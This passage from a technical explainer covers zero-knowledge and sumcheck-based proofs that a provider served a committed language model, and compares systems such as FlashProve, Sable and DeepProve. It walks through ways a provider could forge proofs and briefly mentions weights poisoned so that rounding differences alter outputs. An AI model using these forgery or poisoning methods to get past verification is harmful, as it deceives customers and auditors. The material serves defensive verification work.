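The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 57 = 59. To test whether the provider sent the true g, it picks another random number, say k = 12, and computes g(12) = 22. The provider must then reveal W(5, 12) and X(12, 9), which are 55 and 78. Their product is 4,290, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 97. This matches g(12), so the verifier accepts.

The verifier needed only one value from the polynomial for W and one from the polynomial for X, and it never saw the matrices themselves. A commitment scheme can guarantee both values.

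If the provider changes the 82 in Y to 83, the claimed value of Y(5, 9) becomes 19 while the right-hand side is still 59. The true g no longer passes the first test, so the provider must send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 61k + 51k², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 19. At k = 12 this polynomial gives 27, but the committed matrices give 22. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a false one passes the check at a random k with probability at most 2/97. The verifier must also check the polynomial's degree, a step that Katz's *ZK Proofs* includes in every round. Otherwise, the provider could send a polynomial of very high degree that has the wrong value at 0 and agrees with the true g everywhere else.

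This example needed one round because the sum had two terms. A sum with 2ⁿ terms has n variables, and each round replaces one of them with a random number. If the polynomial has degree at most d in each variable and the field has |F| elements, a false claim survives with probability at most

n × d / |F|

For a matrix product with an inner dimension of 8,192, n is 13 and d is 2, so the bound is 26/|F|. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, which would give an error of about 1 in 82 million. A provider that can retry billions of times could then get a false claim accepted. Solberg therefore draws the random numbers from a larger field, in which each element consists of four numbers modulo the prime. This field has about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the error to about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

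This step adds modest work for the provider. After the provider computes the product, the sumcheck takes a number of operations proportional to the number of entries in the two input matrices, which is much smaller than the number of multiplications needed to compute the product.

The input X of one layer is the output of an earlier layer, so X(12, 9) = 78 is a new claim about that earlier layer, which the provider proves with another sumcheck. The GKR protocol organises a whole computation this way, working backwards from the output and combining several claims about a layer into one, as Sanjaya and colleagues explain. The chain of claims ends at the prompt, which the customer already has.

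### Lookup tables

Some steps in a language model aren't sums or products. Activation functions transform values nonlinearly between matrix products, normalisation rescales a row of numbers to a standard size, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. Low-degree polynomials approximate exponentials and square roots poorly, so everyone agrees in advance on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

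Solberg uses a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the provider looked up 4, 4 and 9. The provider states how often it used each table entry, and the verifier checks that

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

The left side has one term per lookup. The right side has one term per table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry is looked up. If the provider had used a 5 that isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts on the right could cancel it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z. To look up pairs, such as an input a and an output b, the system first combines each pair into a single number, a + βb, where β is random.

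Softmax takes several such lookups. In Solberg's version, the provider names the largest score M in a row and looks up M minus each score in a table of exponentials. The table has no negative inputs, so no score can be larger than M. Another lookup shows that M is one of the scores. The provider then proves the sum of the exponentials with a sumcheck and uses a table of reciprocals to divide by it. Normalisation similarly uses a sumcheck for the sum of squares and a table of inverse square roots. The activation function needs only one lookup per value. The combined table has 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million, but the verifier doesn't read it. The table has its own commitment, which the provider opens at a random point.

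*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) builds its proofs for the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 3 from the same two components, sumcheck and lookups.

### Wrap-around

An equation can hold modulo p but be false for ordinary whole numbers. The top right entry of the small product was 147, and the provider wrote 50. These are equal modulo 97, so no test in that field can distinguish them. But the model may behave very differently depending on which one it uses, for instance when it compares two scores to choose the next token.

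Proof systems can avoid most of the problem by choosing an enormous p. Some use primes of around 254 bits, where nothing a language model computes comes near the limit. Arithmetic with such large numbers is slow, so newer systems often use primes that fit in a single computer word. Solberg's is

p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 2,130,706,433

Adding up 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can give a result of about 2²⁹, a quarter of p. The designer has to prove that both sides of every equation stay below p, and the provider has to prove with range checks that its numbers stay within the limits.

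One of Solberg's examples shows what can happen without limits on the values a provider can claim. To normalise a row, the model scales its sum of squares up or down into a standard range and records the scaling. If the sum is 130,050, an honest provider divides by 4 and gets 32,512, with a remainder of 2. A dishonest provider could claim to have multiplied by 16,384 instead. The true product is 2,130,739,200, which is far outside the range, but it equals p + 32,767 and so becomes 32,767 modulo p, which is inside the range. Every sumcheck would pass because the equation holds modulo p, and the model would continue as if the sum of squares had been about 2. Solberg prevents this by allowing upward scaling only for sums below 65,536. In a test, the verifier rejected a forged row of this kind, but accepted the same proof once the limit was removed from both the prover and the verifier.

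Counting lookups can also fail if a provider looks up the same forbidden value, such as 5, p times. Its terms then add up to p/(Z − 5), which is 0 modulo p, so the equation doesn't detect the forgery. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B involves about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. To prevent this forgery, Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

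### Opening the commitments

Sumcheck ends with claims such as W(5, 12) = 55. The provider can prove them with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a polynomial and lets the provider later prove its value at any point the verifier chooses. An ordinary hash of the weights file wouldn't be enough, because the verifier would need the whole file to compute the value of W.

Chen and colleagues use KZG, a scheme based on elliptic curves. It relies on the fact that if f(x) = y, then f(X) − y divides exactly by X − x. For example, if f(X) = X² + 1, the value at 3 is 10, and (X² − 9)/(X − 3) = X + 3. If the provider claims 11 instead, the division leaves a remainder. The provider commits to f by evaluating it at a secret number τ, which is hidden inside points on the curve. To open the commitment, the provider supplies the quotient's value at τ, hidden in the same way, and the verifier checks that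 the two values satisfy the division relation. The commitment and the opening proof are each a single curve point, however large the polynomial is.

Someone has to generate τ, and anyone who knows it can forge proofs. Groups therefore create the public parameters in a ceremony where each participant contributes a secret. Nobody can recover τ as long as at least one participant is honest.

Solberg's commitments need only a hash function. The provider stretches each column of weights to twice its length with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the values as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points. The stretched versions of two different columns differ in at least half of their positions, so cheating can't be confined to a few positions. The provider hashes the stretched columns into a tree like the one in a transparency log, and the hashes near the top form the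 commitment. To open it at a point, the provider repeatedly folds the stretched data to half its length using random numbers, and the verifier tests the folding at 153 random positions. A dishonest provider passes each test with probability at most about 0.72, and all 153 with probability about 2⁻⁷³.

These tests also leak the weights. Each test reveals four values from every stretched column, and half the values in a column are enough to work out the rest. After about 19,000 proofs, a client will have seen about half the values in each column.

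A zero-knowledge system hides the opened values by mixing in random numbers that only the provider knows, and there must be enough of them to cover every opening. Sanjaya and colleagues can count the openings in advance because the architecture is public, and they size the random mask to match. If the same masked commitment serves many requests, its random numbers may eventually run out. Song's design has no such limit on the number of proofs because each proof uses fresh randomness for every value that depends on the weights.

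### Removing the conversation

In the proof described so far, the verifier must send random numbers while the proof runs. That is impractical for an AI service, since one of Solberg's proofs for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 of them. The evidence also convinces only the verifier who took part, because an outsider reading the record later couldn't rule out that the two sides had agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

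In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider replaces each of the verifier's random numbers with a hash of everything it has sent so far. The verifier recomputes the same hashes. In the matrix example, the provider would obtain v by hashing Y. It could no longer adapt Y to a known v, because changing the second row of Y to (18, 94) would also change v. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check at any time.

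However, the provider can now test false claims in private. If a false claim passes with probability 1/97, the provider can try about a hundred variations and send only the one that passes. The chance of a false claim passing must therefore be tiny compared with the number of attempts anyone could make. Solberg also requires a proof of work, a deliberately slow search that takes about 2³⁰ hashes, before the provider learns the 153 positions. Together with the tests, this lowers the chance to about 2⁻¹⁰³ per hash the provider computes.

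The hash also has to cover the right data. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving the output of models that score other models' answers, hashes the request identifier, the weight commitment and the configuration before it derives any random numbers. If a system leaves out the weight commitment, a mistake cryptographers call weak Fiat–Shamir, a cheating provider can see the random numbers first and then choose a commitment that fits them.

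The security argument for the Fiat-Shamir transform treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that, for any hash function, an attacker can build a computation for which a GKR-based system accepts a false result. The computation has to be designed around the hash, which makes the attack hard to apply to an ordinary transformer whose architecture the verifier already knows. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Schneier on Security, describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks.

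### Running the swap against the proof

Suppose the provider has published the commitment C to model A but uses model B to answer the question about the two medicines. It has to prove that model A produces B's paragraph when given this prompt and this randomness.

It could build the proof from B's weights, which do produce the text, but those weights don't match C. In Solberg's design, the verifier compares the commitments before doing any heavy computation, so it rejects this proof almost at once. Solberg's tests require the verifier to reject a proof made with the wrong weights, as well as proofs in which each message has been corrupted in turn.

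The provider could instead use A's weights and falsify some of the intermediate numbers so that the output is B's paragraph. At least one equation or lookup would then be false, and the probability that the random tests miss it is at most the soundness error. Even if the provider computed 2⁶⁰ hashes in search of a false proof that passes, its chance of success would be less than 1 in 8 trillion.

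If model A happens to give exactly the same paragraph as model B, the statement is true and the provider can prove it, even though it served B's text. The provider gains nothing by using B, because it still has to run A to build the proof.

The provider's best remaining way to cheat is to give the customer a commitment to model B and claim it is for model A. Every check then passes, because the proof can't detect the false label.

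### What the verifier still has to trust

The security of every system depends on some problem being hard to solve. Solberg's relies on a hash function for which nobody can find collisions and whose outputs behave like random numbers. KZG relies on the hardness of a problem on elliptic curves and on at least one honest participant in the ceremony. A large quantum computer would break KZG but is not expected to break hash-based systems.

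The verifier's software and the equations must also be correct. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate requirements, since the cryptography can be secure while the equations fail to describe the model. The wrap-around forgery exploited a missing equation without breaking any cryptography. A random search during development found numbers that would have allowed a similar forgery at another rounding step, before Solberg added a limit there.

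Computer-checked mathematics can remove some of this risk. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses it to prove the soundness of a GKR protocol, but only for the interactive version, without Fiat–Shamir. Anyone who relies on its verifier also trusts the field arithmetic library, the hash implementation, the compiler and the operating system. Solberg's security analysis combines several published theorems about the commitment scheme, but Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers the exact combination. The margin for error at that step is wide, however.

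The customer also needs the right commitment, and can't take it from the server whose work they are checking. Solberg assumes a public registry that lists the commitment for each model and a hash of the lookup tables and other constants. These tables and constants matter as much as the weights, since a provider that could choose its own table of exponentials could change what the model computes. The customer must also supply the nonce and know the full input, including any system prompt. Otherwise the proof may be about a different question from the one they asked.

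For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the published conversion program and check the registry's entry. For a closed model, only the provider can compute the commitment. The provider could commit to weights outside the range the equations assume, which would defeat the protection against wrap-around. A separate proof for each new model, with about 33 billion lookups, could rule this out, but Solberg hasn't built one. That proof still wouldn't show that the committed weights belong to the model the provider advertises. An auditor's test results apply to later proofs only if the auditor confirms that the tested model matches the commitment C, for instance by demanding proofs for the test answers.

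## What do current proofs of language-model inference cover, and what do they cost?

In 2021, researchers used sumcheck to prove inference for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. By 2024, zkLLM could prove inference for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) in under 15 minutes. Solberg lists its largest run as 2,048 tokens of Llama 2 13B, with 986 seconds to commit to the model and then 803 seconds to prove the run on one GPU. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM more narrowly, as a system for particular components such as softmax. Proving used to be many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but a speaker at the AViD Workshop 2026 said several groups had been narrowing the gap over the previous two years.

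Later systems differ in what they prove. One may cover a single token and another the whole reply, and some leave out the random sampling of tokens or the point at which the reply should stop.

### Small models: zkGPT, zkComposer and DeepProve

zkGPT proves GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Gailly and colleagues call it a partial implementation for a single token. Its developers reported a proving time of 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor but, as Solberg notes, didn't state the number of tokens. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT themselves on a machine with 192 cores and 755 GB of memory. A proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds. Running the model on the same machine took 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

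Proving time stopped falling beyond 16 threads because the threads were waiting for data from memory. Increasing the number of tokens from 64 to 256 raised peak memory use from 240.5 GB to 532.4 GB.

Their own system, zkComposer, cuts the model into groups of layers and proves each group separately. The provider commits once to the numbers at each boundary and uses that commitment in the proofs on both sides, so it can't feed a group numbers that the previous group didn't produce. Once those commitments exist, different cores can work on all the proofs in parallel. Splitting GPT-2 by layers made proving up to 4.83 times faster than with zkGPT, and splitting the input text as well raised the maximum speedup to 6.84 times. A provider short of memory can instead make the partial proofs one after another, which cuts peak memory use by a factor of up to 8.1. Even a 6.84-fold speedup on the 64-token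 run would leave proving more than 200 times slower than running the model.

Gailly and colleagues' DeepProve covers every generated token. Like Solberg's system, it checks the finished text rather than following the model token by token, which would need either equations whose number grows with the square of the text's length or equations that imitate a computer's memory. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, which its developers say is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. When the developers spread the proving work over several machines, the rate rose to 1,855 tokens a minute.

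### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype prover for far larger models. The company described the work as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). It was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The layers of such a model contain many small networks and send each token through only a few of them. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of Maverick's parameters, and the prover only has to do the work for those. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover moves the weights through the GPU in layer-sized pieces, so it can run on one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, if the machine has about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

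By default, a FlashProve proof covers this statement:

after this text of up to 1,024 tokens, the committed model's top choice for the next token is t

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, always takes the model's top choice for the next token. The proof checks one such token and takes the text before it as given. Suppose model B wrote the paragraph about the two medicines. The provider could put the question and that paragraph into model A's context window and prove which token model A would write next. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show which model wrote the paragraph.

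To tie the whole paragraph to model A this way, the provider would have to prove every token separately. FlashProve takes about 221 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests, or roughly nine seconds per request. At the rates for full windows, a 200-token reply would take half an hour of GPU time and produce 3.8 GB of proofs.

FlashProve also has an optional policy for replies that the provider has stored. Solberg explains that under this policy the proof checks every token of the reply, but against a looser rule than greedy choice. A strict greedy rule would reject many honest replies, because random sampling often picks a token other than the top one and the integer surrogate sometimes ranks tokens differently from the original model. However, a token from model B also passes wherever it satisfies the looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check the random draws, and if the provider cuts off the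 end of a reply, the rest passes as a shorter reply.

FlashProve's speed depends heavily on batch size. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17.41 tokens a second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reached 123.31, but this size is unreliable on 80 GB cards, according to Anthropic's performance guide. Larger batches make better use of the GPU but keep each customer waiting longer. A proof for one full window takes 58.8 seconds on its own and nearly four minutes in a batch of 24. Constantin reports just one previous proof for this model, which took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is about 900 times faster than that on a single request and about 5,700 times faster in batches of 24, though some of the difference may come from hardware.

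The customer downloads 6.5 MB once and then 18.78 MB for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. The provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Because the commitment also hides the weights, it can support proofs for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. One H100 would take almost five years to reach that limit.

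Pogorelec puts the GPU time for proved inference at about 72 times that of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The comparison used vLLM, a popular program for serving models, on eight H100s.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a different scheme, which shares its name with Meta's model. It avoids this overhead by having the customer's computer evaluate part of the model and check the server's share as the reply is generated. The server does nothing beyond the inference.

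### Sable

Solberg's Sable covers the whole reply. For a given prompt, nonce, temperature and maximum length, each proof shows that

the committed integer model produces exactly these tokens, and the reply ends at a stop token or at the maximum length

The temperature controls how adventurous the random draws are. At zero, the model always takes the top choice. At higher settings, Sable gives each possible token a whole-number weight, which is 4,096 for the top choice and less for the others. It adds up the weights to get a total Z. A hash of the seed and the token's position supplies a random 30-bit number u, and the model computes

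w = uZ / 2³⁰, rounded down

Suppose only three tokens have any weight: "yes" with 4,096, "no" with 2,048 and "perhaps" with 1,024. Z is then 7,168. The numbers from 0 to 4,095 belong to "yes", those from 4,096 to 6,143 to "no", and the rest to "perhaps". If u is 70% of the way through its range, w is 5,017 and the model must output "no". A provider that preferred "yes" couldn't prove that the model had chosen it. In Solberg's tests, covering the draws added 0.08 MiB to the proof and no measurable time.

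The provider can still refuse to answer until a customer's nonce leads to a draw it likes. Solberg suggests that customers count the refusals for each prompt.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds to generate, which costs 6.4 cents at a public rental price of $2.50 an hour. The proof was 134.8 MiB, and a single processor core checked it in 18.8 seconds. These times exclude the roughly 24 minutes the software takes to compile itself for the machine, which it does only once.

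Longer texts cost more per token to prove because the model compares each token with every earlier one, a step called attention. A single text of 16,384 tokens involves four times as many comparisons as four texts of 4,096 tokens combined. Proving the long text took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents, while proving the four shorter ones together took 253 seconds and cost 4.4 cents per text. Putting several texts in one proof reduces privacy, however, because the verifier needs to see all the prompts and replies. The provider therefore can't combine requests from different customers unless an auditor with access to all of them checks the proof.

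A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own serving software. Because the proofs gradually leak the weights, Solberg intends the system for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle proofs of this size.

### Attestable's early figures

Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" until it solved the problem. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares the announcement with the company's technical post, in which the company calls its measurements "alpha results".

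The tests ran Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000. The proofs were between 4.35 and 7.92 MiB, and checking took between 157 and 648 milliseconds. The system accepts at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can normally handle. It converts matrix products to 8-bit integers but, according to the company, proves the other operations in floating point.

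Attestable's results can be roughly compared with Sable's, because Solberg tested a model of almost the same size on texts of the same lengths. Attestable's rates are only 19 to 29% higher, on a different GPU, but its proofs are at least 30 times smaller, and the company says they are zero-knowledge. If the results hold up, the main benefit is to the customer, who has far less to download and check.

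As of 12 August, outsiders couldn't confirm the company's results because it had released nothing that would let them repeat the tests. As noze points out, the company also didn't name its proof system or publish a soundness analysis, so nobody could assess its claim of 100-bit security. It didn't report the prover's memory use either.

### Proving only a sample of the work

Song's FlashProve-Next, which isn't an Anthropic project despite the name, reduces the work by proving random samples. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation before it learns which parts it has to prove. The proof then supports a weaker statement:

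less than a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, and less than a fraction ρ of the tokens break the sampling rule

Song measures the first fraction by computation, so skipping a step counts for more if the step takes more computation. Both fractions are one half by default.

If at least half of the work is wrong, a random sample misses the problem with probability at most 1/2, and 105 independent samples all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts in private would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of finding a false proof that passes. The system uses 315 samples, in three groups of 105.

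This setting would catch a provider that used model B for the whole reply about the medicines, but it wouldn't reliably catch one that replaced a few tokens, for instance to remove "but only with food". Song accepts this limitation because providers cheat mainly to save money. A provider that mixed A's and B's tokens within a reply would have to keep both models loaded and could save less than half the cost. A customer who wants a stricter guarantee can lower the thresholds, but with thresholds of one tenth, each group needs 691 samples and proving costs about 6.6 times as much.

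The measured results are still modest. A 153-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time and was 8 MiB long. The 153-sample version relies on random numbers from an outside source and gives a weaker guarantee than the 315-sample version. Song has also not yet proved that it is zero-knowledge. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.49 seconds, but it proved only one part of the design and left the pieces of the weights it used public.

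### Why tokens per second mislead

| System | What a proof covers | Model and hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Time relative to running the model | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass, or parts of it | Llama 2 13B, A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | — | — | — | Yes |
| zkGPT | One token | GPT-2, 192 cores | 147.7 s for 64 tokens | — | — | About 1,560× | Yes |
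| DeepProve | All generated tokens | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | — | 1 to 3.7 s | — | Yes |
| FlashProve | One greedy token by default | Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | About 221 s for 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB per window | 17 to 21 s | 72 to 94× | Yes |
| Sable | Whole reply, with sampling and stopping | Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | 41 to 50× | No |
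| Attestable (alpha) | — | Gemma 4 31B, H100 | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | — | Yes, by its own account |
| FlashProve-Next | A random sample of the work | Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MiB | — | — | Intended, not yet proved |

FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second, Attestable 53 to 77, and Sable 41 to 65. The FlashProve and Sable figures count prompt tokens as well as reply tokens. Sable's test texts were mostly prompt, with only 16 tokens of reply. A Sable proof takes about the same time however the text is divided between prompt and reply, so it could cover a 2,000-token reply at the same speed. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token of the reply, however long the window is.

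Text length also matters. Attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens but about half of Sable's at 16,384. FlashProve's rate would probably fall if Anthropic extended the window.

To allow for differences in model size, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. For Sable's basic test, this gives

92.5 s / (4,096 × 32.5 billion) ≈ 0.69 picoseconds

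On this measure, FlashProve's figure is 0.56 and zkLLM's is 30.2. The two recent systems are about equally fast on their main test models, and both are roughly 40 to 50 times faster than zkLLM. Newer hardware explains part of the improvement, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the one in the zkLLM test. The measure is also uneven for mixture-of-experts models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, Sable needs between 3.4 and 6.3 picoseconds, partly because it must still handle the commitment to all the weights.

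None of these adjustments accounts for the work of hiding the weights. FlashProve's time includes that work, but Solberg hasn't built this into Sable yet, so how much time it will add is unknown.

How many times longer a proof takes than ordinary inference depends on the baseline. Sable's figure of up to 50 times compares the proof with Solberg's own serving software. The same proof takes about 90 times as long as inference in SGLang, a faster program running the model in 8-bit floating point, which is close to FlashProve's result. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the multiple is only 17, mainly because Solberg's software is slow at generating text with that model. Compared with the time to read the prompt alone, it is 41. *The Cost of Intelligence* describes an overhead of about 1,000 times, but noze noticed that the paper's own timings, 0.6 seconds and 0.008 seconds, give a ratio of 75.

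The share of the text that the model writes can change the multiple even more. Song describes FlashProve's overhead as a multiple of prefill, the stage in which the model reads the whole prompt at once. Writing is much slower because the model produces one token at a time. Solberg's software takes 1.3 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and write the first token of the reply, then 37 milliseconds for each further token. If the model wrote 1,000 of the 4,096 tokens, ordinary inference would take about 38 seconds and the proof would take only 2.4 times as long. But commercial services write replies for many customers at once. With a similar model, Solberg's software produces about 15 times as many tokens per second when it writes 32 replies together, which would raise the multiple back into the tens.

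Customers also need bandwidth and processor time to check proofs. A customer who made 1,000 calls a day and checked a FlashProve proof for each one would download about 19 GB a day and keep one processor core busy for nearly six hours. Sable's 4,096-token proofs would require 141 GB and more than five hours. Attestable's figures imply at most about 8 GB and 11 minutes.

Solberg plans to fix this with recursion. The provider would run the verifier itself, prove that it accepted, and send the customer only this second, smaller proof. Hashing is a large part of the verifier's work, and Solberg estimates that proving the hashing would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens. The circuits for the rest of the verifier's arithmetic and the outer layers that would hide the weights don't exist yet.

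## Is the proved computation the one that was served?

Anthropic says proofs of inference let a provider "prove that each response was produced by that model". For Sable and FlashProve, that model is a whole-number version of the original. Most commercial services run the original in floating point, so a valid proof may be about a slightly different model from the one that produced the reply.

### Why floating-point results vary

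A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation to fit. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512, that leaves only the even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 therefore rounds back to 256, and

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256
256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, which makes such differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

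Each number in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. The GPU splits this sum among many processors in a way that depends on the kernel (the GPU program for that operation) and on how many requests the server is handling at once. Solberg points out that floating-point inference therefore isn't a function of its inputs in the exact sense that a proof needs. The same weights, prompt and seed can give slightly different scores when the server is busy.

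Rounding differences usually have no visible effect. But suppose model A has written "Yes, but only" and scores "with" at 17.31 and "after" at 17.30 for the next word. A tiny rounding difference can give "after" the higher score, and the model then continues from a different text.

Even if a provider fixed the order of every addition, the proof would still have to cover a separate rounding after each one. With integers, the order doesn't matter and a long sum needs rounding only once, at the end, so most provers use an integer surrogate.

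### How far the surrogate departs from the original

Solberg's conversion program turns a BF16 model into one with no floating-point steps. Numbers passing between layers have 24 bits, inputs to matrix products have 8 bits, and all scales are powers of two. The program also builds a random rotation into the weights to spread out unusually large values so they don't use up the 8-bit range.

Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given the same preceding text, both versions ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher, which means the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens was about 8% lower.

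About a third of the gap comes from storing queries and keys in 8 bits. Attention multiplies these vectors to set how much one token influences another. For the newer Qwen3 models, Solberg chose more carefully how to divide the scale between queries and keys, which adds no computation to the proof. This removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B. Both integer models then scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

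The small benchmark losses are compatible with frequent disagreement over tokens, because many disagreements are probably between two words that would both do. For a proof, though, every token has to match. If the versions agreed at each position independently with probability 0.863, the chance that they would write the same 200-token reply would be

0.863²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹³

Real replies should match more often than this, since a model's predictions tend to be more confident on its own text than on a Wikipedia article. But a provider that served the BF16 version and tried to prove the integer one would still fail on many replies it had served honestly.

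FlashProve's surrogate starts from another party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg reports that the surrogate's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of WikiText-2 text, and that its developers ran no task benchmarks. By the same rough calculation, at a 6.8% difference, all 200 tokens would match in less than one in a million replies. For a prover called *Seal, Then Sample*, Song reports about 85% agreement with a 32-bit original. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the models differ.

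### Serving the surrogate

A provider can remove the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, as Solberg intends. The proof then covers the exact reply the customer received. The customer gets an approximation of the advertised model, openly labelled as such.

An integer model can lose more accuracy than the secretly quantized models that proofs are supposed to expose. In tests by Cai and colleagues, an 8-bit copy of the larger Llama 3 model lost only 0.4 points on a broad knowledge test. Solberg therefore wants anyone who deploys an integer model to report its accuracy. Published scores and safety tests of the original model don't establish how the integer version performs.

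A provider that keeps serving the floating-point model needs a looser rule, such as FlashProve's policy for stored replies. Some of model B's tokens also pass that policy.

A developer could also exploit the mismatch. Song cites research on weights poisoned so that normally harmless rounding differences between two ways of running a model change its output. An auditor who tested only the integer version of such a model could miss behaviour that appears only in the served version.

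If the weights are secret, even an exact proof is little evidence of how much work the provider did. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which the provider commits to a model with the advertised number and size of layers but fills many of them with zeros or simple patterns. The proof is valid because the reply did come from the committed weights, yet the model takes far less computation to run than its size suggests.

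### Checking the floating-point run itself

FlashProve-Next, Song's design from November 2026, does not use a surrogate. The provider runs its usual software and records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. For each randomly sampled part, the proof system recalculates the output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is close enough to the result.

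A fixed tolerance wouldn't work. Suppose that a sum contains the terms 1,000 and −999, and that each may be off by one part in 256, the largest relative error from rounding to BF16. The exact answer is 1, but an honest computer could be off by as much as

(1,000 + 999) / 256 ≈ 7.8

A tolerance of 5% of the answer would reject this honest result, while a tolerance wide enough for every case would also let a provider cheat. Song therefore calculates a separate tolerance for each result from the size of the terms and the rounding limits of the hardware and software. The provider commits to these limits in advance, and a public maximum stops it from choosing very loose ones.

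Each check starts from the numbers the software used, so permitted errors don't build up from one part to the next. When Song tried checking only the beginning and end of each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the permitted error was typically about 10⁸⁸ times as large as the change the layer made, so the check would accept almost anything.

In Song's tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honestly computed parts fell outside the tolerance, though the closest used 99.4% of it. Later tests on five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, covered another 3.8 million parts and rows and also produced no false alarms. When Qwen2.5-0.5B answered in place of Qwen3-0.6B, 82% of the computation was out of tolerance, compared with 68% when the weights were replaced with simulated 8-bit ones. The text-based tests described earlier could hardly detect 8-bit copies.

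### Where the 105 samples come from

Suppose that a share s of the computation is wrong. One random check finds an error with probability s and misses with probability 1 − s. All of k independent checks miss with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If half the work is wrong and the provider has only one attempt, ten random checks would catch the provider 99.9% of the time. But under the Fiat–Shamir transform, a hash of the provider's commitment picks the sample, so the provider can alter the commitment and retry in private until the sample contains no bad parts.

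Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of a false acceptance to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Half of that, 2⁻⁴¹, goes to the risk that the samples miss, and the rest covers other failures in the proof. The number of samples must therefore satisfy

2⁶⁴ × (1 − s)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

With s = 0.5, this becomes 2⁶⁴⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹, so k must be at least 64 + 41 = 105. For other thresholds,

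k = 105 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − s), rounded up

| Threshold s | Samples per group | Samples in three groups | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1× |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95× |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1× |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6× |

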